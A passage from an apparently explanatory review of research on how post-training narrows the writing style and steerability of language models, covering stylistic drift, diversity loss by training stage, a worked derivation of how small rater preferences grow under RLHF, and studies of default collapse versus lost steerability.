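- The post-trained version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, which all ended up at nearly the same point far towards the informational end. Its average drift therefore combines a general change of style with some outright breakdowns.
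- GPT-3.5 in completion mode, in which it continues text without a chat format, came close to human style with normal randomness in its choice of words. With the randomness turned off, it was the second worst of all the settings tested.

When the researchers compared GPT-3.5's chat version with its completion version, they found that the style of fiction had shifted a great deal, while journalism and academic writing had hardly changed. This may be because journalism and academic prose are already at the informational end of Biber's first dimension, so a model with an informational default changes them little, and readers may not notice the default. Casual emails and most fiction are at the other end. But the completion version had also been through post-training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training.

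Base and post-trained models could not be compared in Czech, because neither base model, Llama 3.1 or davinci-002, produced usable Czech text. All the other models were much further from human style in Czech than in English. The best of them, Claude 3 Opus, scored about 40, which only the very worst settings exceeded in English. Pretraining data contains far less Czech than English, so the models may have learned fewer styles in Czech. If so, post-training would not be the cause of much of the drift from human style.

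In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) measured how varied models' sentence structures are. They gave models the headline and first three words of *New York Times* articles and had them write the opening paragraph. A program based on a formal grammar of English then identified every grammatical construction. The researchers measured variety with the Shannon index, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of constructions that are of type i. If a text uses two constructions equally often, H is 0.69. If it uses one of them 90% of the time, H falls to 0.33.

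Journalists used the widest range of constructions, followed by older base models and then newer post-trained models. For word types, which the grammar classifies by how words behave in a sentence, the base models had more variety than the journalists, and the post-trained models again had less than the base models. The journalists' writing barely changed between 2023 and 2025, so a change in news style does not explain the result.

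Short sentences, such as "Boiler's gone again," almost disappeared in the post-trained models. Only 1% to 4% of their sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 35% to 39% of the base models' and about a third of the journalists'.

However, this study compares older base models with newer post-trained ones, not with post-trained versions of the same models. The two groups also differ in pretraining data and often in size. Mistral 7B appears in both groups, and its share of short sentences fell from 38% to 4%, but the post-trained one is a later version. The prompts differed too. Gude and colleagues told the newer models to write as professional journalists, in one paragraph of two or three sentences, and fitting a whole story into so few sentences tends to make each one long.

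They also noticed that the newer models avoided names, dates and measurements, and that GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone. They suspect that developers have trained these models not to make up facts. A model given only a headline has no real quotations to report, so some of the lost variety may come from avoiding made-up facts and have little to do with voice.

### Whether the context explains it

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* argues that post-training does not cause the default style. A base model learns how people write in each kind of document, from recipes to novels. But people mostly ask chatbots to explain things, and explanatory documents have far more headings and lists than text in general. A model that reproduces them faithfully will therefore look unusual when compared with the average of all text. Some features also reinforce themselves. Once a model has written "1.", it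 will almost certainly write "2.", whereas one semicolon does little to make another more likely.

If this is right, a base model given the same requests should show the same habits. The study reports that it does, because the difference between base and post-trained versions was not statistically significant in any of four pairs. The figures below are averages over the study's style features, so a figure of 10 means that the model used a feature, on average, 10 times as often as people do.

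| | Base | Post-trained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The figure more than doubled in three of the four pairs and did not rise in the fourth. A p-value of 0.26 means that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in four if post-training had no effect. The result is compatible with no effect, but also with a large one that the test was too weak to confirm. Four pairs are too few for a simple count of rises to reach the usual threshold of one in 20. If the figure were equally likely to rise or fall in each pair, it would rise in all four one time in 16.

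Since these are ratios, one rare feature can also dominate an average. Headings make up more than four-fifths of the figure for the post-trained OLMo. In the one pair where the average fell, about 60% of the base model's figure comes from the phrase "delve into", which it used 178 times as often as people do, though still only about once in 10,000 tokens. Judging from the study's numbers, the post-trained model would have the higher average in this pair too if that phrase were left out. The Mistral row does not compare a matched pair, since the base model is version 0.3 and the post-trained model is version 0.2.

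The "delve into" result does support part of the study's case. The model that used the phrase most, relative to people, was a base model, so post-training did not cause that use, although many people regard the phrase as typical of ChatGPT. The model may have learned it from formal prose on the web or from chatbot text in the pretraining data.

The choice of prompts also made a difference hard to find. The study used only 15, all asking for expository writing, such as an analysis of the benefits and drawbacks of remote work. Any model is likely to write formally and organise its text well in response to such prompts. In the GPT-3.5 comparison, the two versions also differed least in informational writing. And because the study compares these essays with text of every kind, not with human essays on the same topics, it cannot show which features are particular to models and which are typical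 of essays.

However, context also strongly influences style, and some of the best evidence comes from researchers who favour base models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* includes a test in which GPT-3.5 received the long set of standing instructions that ChatGPT used in 2023, beginning "You are ChatGPT". Without any retraining, its style ended up closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to that of GPT-3.5 with a short instruction. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' short stories, adding an instruction alone removed most of the base model's extra variety on one collection.

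The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that the wording of the prompt has no effect. But context alone cannot explain the fiction results. Most post-trained models moved towards informational prose even when they were given 500 words of a story and told to continue in the same style. Detectors could also distinguish the post-trained models' text from their base models' text when the prompts were identical.

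The two explanations may partly describe the same thing. Instruction tuning may teach a model to treat any text as something to answer helpfully, even the middle of a short story. The model's style would then suit the context it infers, but post-training would have caused it to infer the wrong one.

### One style or several

Post-training can reduce habits that people expect it to increase. The em dash is probably the most famous supposed sign of AI writing. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) counted em dashes in essays by the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model produced four in 8,186 words, and the post-trained model produced none in 9,241. The post-trained model also used fewer headings, lists and bold phrases, five in total compared with the base model's 28.

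The base model's four em dashes are a small sample. At that rate, we would expect between four and five in the post-trained model's essays, and would see none by chance about 1% of the time. However, this assumes that em dashes occur independently, and all four could have come from one essay. The absence of em dashes in the post-trained model's writing is better established, since Freeburg found none in about 40,000 words by this model and the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

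Other companies' models behave very differently. Freeburg gave twelve post-trained models the same ten essay topics and found these rates per 1,000 words:

| | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.0 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 |

The human essays ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so no model in the table used more em dashes than the human writer who used the most. Freeburg attributes the differences between models to post-training, because all of them learned from broadly similar web text. This is plausible, especially for the sharp fall between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, but OpenAI has not released the base models needed to check it. Llama's base model is public, and post-training appears to have removed its habit of using em dashes, which many readers associate with chatbots.

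The first premise, that post-trained models share a style, therefore needs some qualification. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* found that most models drift the same way on several dimensions, but when the researchers grouped models by their overall profile, those from the same company usually did not end up together. Reinhart and colleagues used a classifier to identify which of six models, or a person, had written each text. It was right 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing, so the models must have distinct habits. Yet post-trained models evidently have features in common too, because one detector, Pangram, flagged at least 95% of the continuations from each of the 11 post-trained models in the experiment on internal activity.

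### The stage at which variety falls

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used the released stages of Olmo 3 7B to study which part of post-training might be responsible for the change. Three lines of training start from the same base model. The Think models learn to reason at length before answering. The Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models skip instruction tuning and DPO and go straight to reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with checkable answers.

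Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to each prompt from the same model. They used a network to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured variety as the average distance between the lists. The table shows how much variety each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks.

| | Instruction tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
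|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety happened during instruction tuning, while a substantial part of Instruct's happened during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues connect this difference with the training examples. Think was trained on about 2.3 million answers from only two other language models, and its answers became as uniform as theirs. Instruct started from the instruction-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62% of its variety, and regained some of it through further training on answers from a wider range of sources. The 38% in the table is therefore Instruct's net loss before DPO. DPO then had more variety left to remove from Instruct than from Think.

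Because the method and the examples changed together in these models, the study does not establish exactly how much each contributed. It does show that the same sequence of methods can have its main effect at different stages, so a finding that variety falls during DPO or instruction tuning in one model needs checking before it is applied to another. Since both lines ended at about the same level, broader examples appear to have delayed the loss of variety without preventing it.

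The RL-Zero models kept almost all their variety, which shows that post-training need not make a model's answers uniform. But the RL-Zero models solved only between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think. A language model judge rated their stories no better than the base model's, but preferred those by Think and Instruct more than 97% of the time.

Some of the lost variety was useless, because it came from wrong answers that training removed. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the fall in variety remained on a programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. Researchers can't make this correction for most writing, such as a covering letter or an email, because it has no correct answer.

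These figures also measure how much the answers vary in meaning, not in voice. On a separate measure of variety in wording, the post-trained models matched or exceeded the base model. When they wrote stories, Think's score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The base model's low score for wording may partly reflect its tendency to repeat itself. Even so, writing sixteen stories with nearly the same plot in different words is a different problem from writing sixteen stories in the same voice. Li and colleagues' short stories are better evidence about variety of style, because a gap remained between the two models when both had the same instruction.

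## Why training on human ratings can narrow style

Preference optimization can make a model almost always write in a style that raters only slightly prefer. This follows from the exact solution to the training objective.

### How a small preference grows

RLHF gives a model credit for answers that raters like and penalises it for moving away from the model it started as. Dierking and colleagues write this as a search for the model π that maximises, on average over prompts,

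E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)

- x is a prompt and y is a complete answer to it.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the base model's probability. Developers often start from an instruction-tuned model, whose probabilities then take the place of π₀.
- r(x, y) is the reward, a score for how much raters would like the answer. E[r(x, y)] is its average over the model's answers.
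- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(y | x) ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they move apart.
- β sets the strength of the penalty. A larger β means a weaker penalty. Many papers use β for the penalty's weight, so a large β in those papers is a small one here.

The solution is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(βr). The odds between two answers are their base odds times exp(β × the difference in reward).

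Suppose a base model is equally likely to write an email in a polished or a plain style, and the polished style earns 0.2 more reward. This is a weak preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of converting rewards into predicted choices, raters would pick the polished email about 55% of the time. At β = 10, however, the odds of the trained model choosing the polished style become exp(2), or 7.4 to 1, so it does so 88% of the time. At β = 20, the odds become exp(4), or about 55 to 1, and the share rises to 98%.

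The model shifts so far toward the polished style because the penalty is small compared with the gain. Writing every email in that style would raise the average reward by 0.1. The divergence would be ln 2, or 0.69, for a penalty of 0.07 at β = 10 and 0.035 at β = 20. The model still writes a few plain emails because the penalty for each further reduction rises steeply as their share nears zero.

### When an instruction competes with the reward

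Now suppose the user asks for a plain email, which raises the base model's odds of writing one to 20 to 1. If the reward doesn't depend on the request and is still 0.2 higher for the polished style, training at β = 20 multiplies the odds of that style by 55. The plain style then appears only 27% of the time, down from 95% in the base model.

The result is very different if the model is also rewarded for following the user's instructions. The table shows how often the plain style appears.

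| | Base model | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| Plain style requested, no credit for compliance | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| Plain style requested, credit of 0.2 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Plain style requested, credit of 0.3 | 95% | 98% | 99% |

A credit of 0.2 cancels the raters' preference for polish, so training doesn't change how the base model responds to the request. With a credit of 0.3, stronger training pressure makes the model more likely to follow the request. The credit applies only when someone has made a request, so the default is equally strong in every case. Whether preference optimization overrides users therefore depends on what the raters or the reward model score. A reward model may well fail to learn the credit if few of its training comparisons involve a request for plain writing and the polished answer usually wins in the rest.

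In this example, the request still multiplies the odds of the plain style by 20 after training, but the reward outweighs it. Dong and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that this can happen with real instructions. They told five post-trained models to write like people aged 6, 12, 18 or 25 and compared the reading level of the text with the target. The models' average errors ranged from 1.7 to 3.4 school grades, typically because they wrote above the requested level. The researchers then measured how the age instruction changed each model's scores at each token, compared with a standard assistant instruction, and added that difference a second time. This reduced the error in all five models, by 0.2 to 1.3 grades, which would be very unlikely if the instruction had no effect to amplify. In the worked example, the same step would raise the plain style from 27% to 88%. But Dong and colleagues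 tested no base models, so their results do not show that preference training caused the errors.

The formula describes ideal training, in which a model can adjust its answers to each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit it learns from one kind of request can spread to others. Training can also weaken the effect of an instruction, as Dierking and colleagues found when they trained models towards one side of a disagreement.

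In practice, training can narrow even features that the reward does not score. The last stage of training for Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models used rewards for checkable answers. Karouzos and colleagues report that this stage had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is equivalent to an infinite β. Correct answers earn the same reward however they are worded, so under the formula their relative odds should not change. Yet the wording became more uniform on nearly all tasks. On a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct's answers also lost variety of meaning during this stage. The loss equaled 37% of the base model's variety, probably because training settled on the most common correct method.

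### Raters' preference for familiar text

The worked example assumes that raters slightly prefer one style. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reason. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and to regard it as more truthful. Raters may therefore favour the more typical of two equally good answers.

To test this, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They measured how typical each answer was by the average log-probability per token that a base model gave it. For each standard deviation of difference in typicality, the odds that raters found the more typical answer more helpful were multiplied by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the base model.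 In a separate test with five base models and four datasets, one of them rated by GPT-4, the base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability 52% to 62% of the time. The preference for typical answers is therefore modest, and switching to machine ratings does not avoid it.

The evidence that familiarity causes the preference is weaker. Of two equally correct answers, the clearer and better organised one could be both more probable and more helpful, so raters may prefer it because it is helpful. If raters do favour familiar text, collecting more ratings would not remove that bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would reproduce it.

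*Verbalized Sampling* adds the bias to the formula by splitting the reward into the answer's true usefulness, r_true, and a bonus for typicality, α ln π₀(y | x), where α is the strength of the bias. In the notation used here, the solution becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + αβ) exp(β r_true(x, y))

If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, and raising probabilities to that power makes the likely answers even more likely. The model's answers become less varied, even when all of them are equally useful.

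The exponent applies to individual answers, which gives a formulaic style an advantage. Suppose the base model writes plainly 60% of the time, spread evenly over 600 possible emails, and in the polished style 40% of the time, spread evenly over only 40 stock emails. Each plain email then has a probability of 0.1% and each polished one 1%. An exponent of 2 raises the polished style's share from 40% to 87%. A preference for familiar text could therefore produce a default voice that the base model used less than half the time, if that voice relied on predictable phrases.

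We can't calculate the size of this effect from the HelpSteer results. The α estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 come from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which may be hundreds of times larger.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy based on their theory. If training has made one joke about coffee dominate, asking for five jokes with their probabilities might bring out the range that the base model learned. This raised the average score for jokes from 30.0 to 62.5 on a 100-point measure of variety in meaning. But asking for five jokes without probabilities already reached 58.8, so most of the gain came from asking for a list. Much of the variety was therefore still available after post-training, but the results do not establish that typicality bias had hidden it. The test also measured variety in jokes, which is different from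 variety in voice.

### Uniform examples and the chat format

Instruction tuning can also narrow style, but it works differently because it trains a model to reproduce example answers. An ideal model would end up with the same mixture of styles as its examples, so if 55% of the example emails were polished, about 55% of the model's emails would be too. With preference optimization at β = 20, by contrast, the model wrote polished emails 98% of the time when raters preferred them only 55% of the time.

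*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that instruction tuning has no built-in tendency to reduce variety. Depending on the model and the data, outputs could be too uniform or too varied compared with the target, and further training could correct either problem. We should therefore expect instruction tuning to narrow style when the training examples vary little in style.

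Results from the Olmo 3 models support this explanation for variety of meaning. Think, which had two source models, lost the most variety on questions about values and common misconceptions. Instruct's wider range of examples then restored a median of 40% of the variety Think had lost in instruction tuning.

Those examples may have varied less in voice than in content. The sources Karouzos and colleagues name are GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, all post-trained OpenAI models. A model trained on their answers could learn to say a wider range of things and still pick up the style of OpenAI's chatbots. The preferences of OpenAI's raters could therefore influence the model even if its own developer never hired raters.

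Another proposed cause is the fixed chat format. The markers that separate requests from answers could become a cue for the assistant's style, much as "Dear Sir" is a cue for a formal letter. Karouzos and colleagues and *Verbalized Sampling* both cite 2025 work by Yun and colleagues that links chat templates to a loss of variety. This resembles the context-shift explanation, except that post-training creates the cue.

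The format can't be the whole cause, because Anand and colleagues still found a gap in detection rates when the prompts had no chat markers. Karouzos and colleagues tested a different part of the format by making the Think models skip their written reasoning and answer immediately. Variety did not recover overall. The largest exception they report was in stories, where the variety score rose by 0.046, about a seventh of what post-training had removed. They left the chat markers in place, so their experiment provides little evidence about the markers' effect.

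### The Assistant as a default character

Post-training may also affect style by giving the model a default character, whose way of talking is the default voice. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such a character inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. They discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role, then averaged its internal activity while it wrote the rest. They also averaged its activity for answers in which it behaved normally.

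They then found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from characters such as bards and tricksters to roles such as evaluators and analysts. The model's normal behaviour was within 3% of the full range from the analysts' end, but nearer the middle on the other main directions. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the model's normal activity and its average activity when fully playing the roles. This axis points in much the same direction as the one along which the roles differed most.

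To check that the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues added or subtracted it while the models wrote. When Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After a push away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. A stronger push made Llama and Gemma write in mystical, poetic prose, so the axis influences style as well as the identity a model claims.

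The character seems to draw on material from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues added the axis to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and prompted them with "My job is to", the continuations mentioned supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting, more often and religious work less often. Post-training may have selected and modified a helpful kind of person that the base model could already imitate. This would help explain why a base model can produce some assistant-like prose in a suitable context.

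Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to this character. In simulated conversations, a model's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message. It moved away from the assistant end when users asked for a particular authorial voice, such as one that was "rougher, more ironic", but stayed there when they asked for revisions to a draft, including one to make it less "buzzwordy". Asking for an email in one's own voice might therefore move the model further from its default character than asking it to tidy up a draft, even if the user wants the same result.

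This is only indirect evidence about steerability, because a model can move away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis without reaching the voice the user wants. The main directions along which roles differ also account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' internal activity during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think much of the rest reflects content and syntax. Syntax is a large part of what style measures pick up. The direction that Anand and colleagues removed to make text look less machine-written may be related to the Assistant Axis, but neither study compares the two.

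Experience at Anthropic suggests that changing a model's default character does not necessarily change its behaviour everywhere. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar problem. Training a model on ethical dilemmas like those in a test improved its results on that test but not on separate audits, while training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs had broader effects.

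These observations are about conduct, and prose style may behave differently. The default voice spreads widely, appearing even when a model continues a short story or a television script. One possible reason is that almost every post-training example contains an assistant's answer, whereas training aimed at a particular trait covers far fewer situations. If so, a model trained to match users' styles in emails might still write their letters and speeches in the default voice.

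## The difference between a strong default and a lost ability

Dierking and colleagues, who study the perspectives that models take, draw much the same distinction between default collapse and steerability loss, both of which come in degrees. In default collapse, a model nearly always answers from one perspective when the prompt leaves the perspective open. In steerability loss, instructions to take another perspective become less effective, so users need stronger or less natural prompts to get it, or can't get it at all.

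To tell a strong default from a lost ability, a researcher has to prompt the model for a different voice. The researcher also has to test the model from before post-training, both with that prompt and with one that doesn't ask for a different voice, as in the four-condition test.

### Training models towards one side

Dierking and colleagues made this comparison for values, where it is easier to tell which side an answer takes than it is in prose. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions. For example, planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open reflect different attitudes to uncertainty. Other questions set personal choice against loyalty to a group, or deference to a leader against an equal say.

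For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model to choose the answers at one end and another copy to choose those at the other, for 12 runs per model. They used instruction tuning on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini. They also used RLHF on Llama and DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. At intervals during training, they tested each copy on questions it had not seen, including every question about work or family, which they had kept out of training.

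The default prompt only asked the question. The steering prompt also described one end of the dimension as a principle and told the model to follow it without exception. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching answer for both ends, so a model that always takes the same side scores zero. The table shows the results of instruction tuning on Llama 3.1, averaged over the 12 runs. The last row comes from a recognition test and the last column from a round of retraining, both described below.

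| | Before training | After one-sided training | After retraining on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which answer fits either side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The 50% is an average over pairs of copies trained to take opposite sides. Each copy took its trained side on almost every question, even when the prompt told it to take the other. The results for work and family were almost the same, so the model had not merely learned what to say about particular topics.

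The DPO runs show most clearly that a strong default and a lost ability are separate problems. With weak training pressure (a β of 0.5), GPT-4.1 mini took the trained side almost every time by default, but its steerability stayed above 80%. At a β of 20, its steerability fell below 25%, but its default was about equally strong, so measuring only the defaults would have shown hardly any difference between the two models.

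With RLHF, stronger pressure increased the default and made steerability fall faster. Dierking and colleagues also simulated disagreement among raters by reversing the preferred answer on some training questions. At the strongest pressure, the model took the majority's side 93% of the time when a quarter of the answers were reversed, compared with 92% when the raters were unanimous. Reversing 45% still produced a default of 70%. These RLHF figures are less certain than the others because the trained models often gave less than half of their probability to the two answer letters the test compares.

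The experiment isolates the effect of one-sided training, but it does not reproduce how developers train a chatbot. GPT-4.1 mini was already post-trained when the experiment began. The training data contained no requests for the other side, whereas a developer's data usually includes many kinds of requests. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

### When the model writes its own answer

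Choosing between two answers is not much like writing an email, so Dierking and colleagues also removed the options and had the models answer in their own words. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 7, where 7 means the answer fully takes the requested side and 4 means it is neutral.

Steerability lasted longer in these written answers than in multiple-choice answers. When the prompt asked for the side that training opposed, Llama scored 6.28 before training and 5.94 after 48 training steps. By then its multiple-choice steerability had dropped from 88% to 27%. After 1,314 steps, it followed both instructions on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions, but its written answers scored 4.89, slightly on the requested side.

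Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A multiple-choice answer flips as soon as one option becomes slightly more probable than the other, while an average rating moves gradually. The training also used only multiple-choice questions, so the habit had to spread to written answers before it could make them worse. Developers train chatbots directly on prose, so the delay may not occur in chatbots.

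On written answers, all the models in the RLHF runs became less steerable as training went on, but those under weak pressure ended up the worst. This does not fit the idea that more pressure always reduces steerability more. The final score was 4.31 at a β of 10 and 5.38 at a β of 1,000. The comparison is shaky because about a third of the answers in both cases were malformed and did not count, but it suggests that the length of training matters separately from how far the penalty lets a model move.

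### "Can't" and "won't"

Dierking and colleagues separated "can't" failures, in which a model does not identify the requested answer, from "won't" failures. They gave the models a principle, a question and its two answers, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. They told the models that this was not a question about their own preferences. A question counted as recognised only if the model was right for both ends of the dimension.

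Recognition fell along with steerability, from 76% to 11%, and the model also failed to recognise most of the questions on which steering failed. The researchers conclude that the failures were mainly of the "can't" kind. But at the end of training, the model recognised the right answers on 11% of questions and followed the instructions on fewer than 1%, so on at least 10% of questions it could identify the requested answer but did not give it.

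They then retrained the collapsed models on recognition questions alone, with no instructions to take a side. Steerability rose to 95%, while the trained default remained at 90%. Scores for written answers also recovered to 6.63, higher than before the one-sided training, although 13% of the answers were unusable. In one of the 12 runs, however, the default fell to 35%.

This recovery is good evidence that one-sided training had not erased the ability, since a short course of training on a different task brought it back. It is weaker evidence that the models had stopped understanding the principles. One-sided training taught them to pick the same side whenever they saw a question of this type, and the recognition test uses the same question with the same two answers. A model that picked its usual side out of habit would fail the test whether or not it understood the principle. The retraining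 data would break that habit, because the correct answer was on each side equally often. Dierking and colleagues warn that the recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so practice with one may carry over to the other.

A replication with questions from Pew opinion surveys also weakens the evidence for a link between recognition and steering. The two sides were the majority views of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. One-sided training lowered steerability on the political questions from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Retraining on recognition still raised both to about 65%.

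Dierking and colleagues also propose stance-distribution matching, a method meant to keep a default from becoming total. It penalises a model when the mix of perspectives across its answers departs from a mix chosen by the developer. In theory, the share of each perspective becomes proportional to p^(1−α) q^α, where p is its share under ordinary preference optimization, q is the developer's target, and α runs from 0 to 1 as the penalty gets stronger. In the earlier example, training at a β of 20 made 98% of emails polished, and a target of one half with an α of 0.8 would lower that share to 69%. In two trial runs, the method moved the mix of answers towards the target, though not all the way. It gives a user who says nothing about style a plain email more often, but the researchers have not tested whether it helps a user who asks for one.

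### Information that a model has but does not use

A model may hold the information it needs for a task and still show a "can't" failure. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared models' answers with those of probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Both had to judge whether the same German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. Laubrock tested six base models and their post-trained versions, and scored both answers and probes with d′, which is 0 for guessing and negative when the judgments tend to be reversed.

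The probes did well, with a median d′ of 1.35 on chat messages and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' own answers often scored close to 0, and some scored clearly below it. Post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average. Where developers had released intermediate checkpoints, most of the decline occurred during instruction tuning. Yet a probe trained on a base model's representation of the texts worked almost as well on the post-trained model, so the post-trained model still contained the relevant information. Most of the base models had also answered badly, so post-training caused only part of the problem.

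Laubrock then added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles to a small instruction-tuning run on the OLMo 2 7B base model. This raised d′ on the newspaper passages from −0.06 to 2.18, and the probes again showed little change in how the model represented the texts. But the same training lowered d′ on the chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58, because the model had learned to rely on features that distinguish AI news from human news, and those features indicate the opposite in chat.

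Post-training can also improve the use of information. Probes classified negated statements, such as one that a city is not in China, as true or false with perfect accuracy, but the Apertus base model tended to get them backwards. Instruction tuning made its answers perfect. Laubrock searched two instruction-tuning datasets. Both contained thousands of true-or-false questions, but neither contained a request to judge whether a person or an AI had written something. This suggests that post-training improves the uses of information that its examples cover and can damage other uses.

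These results concern how well models tell people from machines when reading, so they don't directly show whether models can tell one person from another or how they write. They still affect how we should interpret the recognition test, which relies on the model's answer and so cannot separate a model that has lost the information from one that has stopped using it. The quick recovery fits the second possibility better. Laubrock's chat results also suggest that brief retraining may not reliably restore a model's sense of style, because what it learns from emails could mislead it about letters.

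### Learning from the examples in a prompt

Dierking and colleagues controlled the training but used artificial data. Sorensen and colleagues used real data but did not control the training, comparing base models with the post-trained versions that companies had released. They distinguish in-context steerability from capability elicitation. The five emails test in-context steerability because they give the model new information. In capability elicitation, examples only show the model which of its existing skills to use, as when a few English sentences with their French translations show it that the task is translation.

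Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, was built to measure in-context steerability. In many of the tasks, a model receives several responses by one person, such as survey answers or ratings, and has to predict the next. The researchers tested the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt formats on the post-trained models and kept the best result, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain a poor score. For comparison, they ran the same test on eight sets of general knowledge and reasoning questions.

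| | Comparisons | Post-trained model worse | No significant difference | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on steerability tasks | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Loss on free-text steerability tasks | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Accuracy on general skills | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The published counts in the first and last rows each fall one short of the total. Two of the seven gains came from predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what preference optimization trains a model to do. The post-trained models could evidently still learn from examples in general, but they had trouble when the examples called for responses unlike those they would have given anyway.

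### The problem with loss

The free-text results, which look the most damaging, are measured by loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the person's actual response. Confident mistakes raise loss sharply. Suppose two models predict someone's choices between two options, and both are right 70% of the time. One always gives its prediction a probability of 70%, and its average loss is 0.61. The other always gives it 99%, and its average loss is 1.39. Their best guesses are equally good, so the second model's higher loss does not mean that it made less use of the examples.

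In one of the study's tasks, models had to predict which numbers a person would think belonged to a set. Post-training raised Gemma's accuracy slightly, from 64.3% to 65.6%, but more than doubled its loss, from 0.71 to 1.80. It also made Gemma's and Qwen's stated probabilities less reliable in all ten comparisons. Overconfidence therefore accounts for much of the higher loss.

Accuracy avoids this objection because it depends only on a model's top answer. It fell significantly in five times as many comparisons as it rose, so overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation. But the average change was close to zero in the 15 comparisons for which Sorensen and colleagues give exact accuracy figures, which are the ones they later used to test their own method. The post-trained model was less accurate in nine of these and more accurate in six.

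An email is free text, and the free-text tasks have no accuracy figure to show whether a model has lost an ability or only has a strong default. Their loss depends on both what people say and how they say it. On a set of people's written opinions, Gemma's loss rose from 928 to 1,070 with post-training. The post-trained model may have predicted different opinions, or the same opinions in tidier sentences, and the total loss doesn't show which.

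Overconfidence still does harm when a model has to write. Suppose the email user leaves out the greeting 30% of the time. A model that includes a greeting 99% of the time has the right top answer, since the user usually includes one too. But only 1% of its emails would leave out the greeting, compared with 30% of the user's. This failure would show up in the model's loss but not in its accuracy.

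### Training a model to adapt

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may create expectations too strong for examples to override, or may concentrate too much on tasks with one right answer. They did not test these explanations, but they developed a remedy called Spectrum Tuning, which trains a base model on part of Spectrum Suite. Each training text describes a task and then gives a series of examples in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs.

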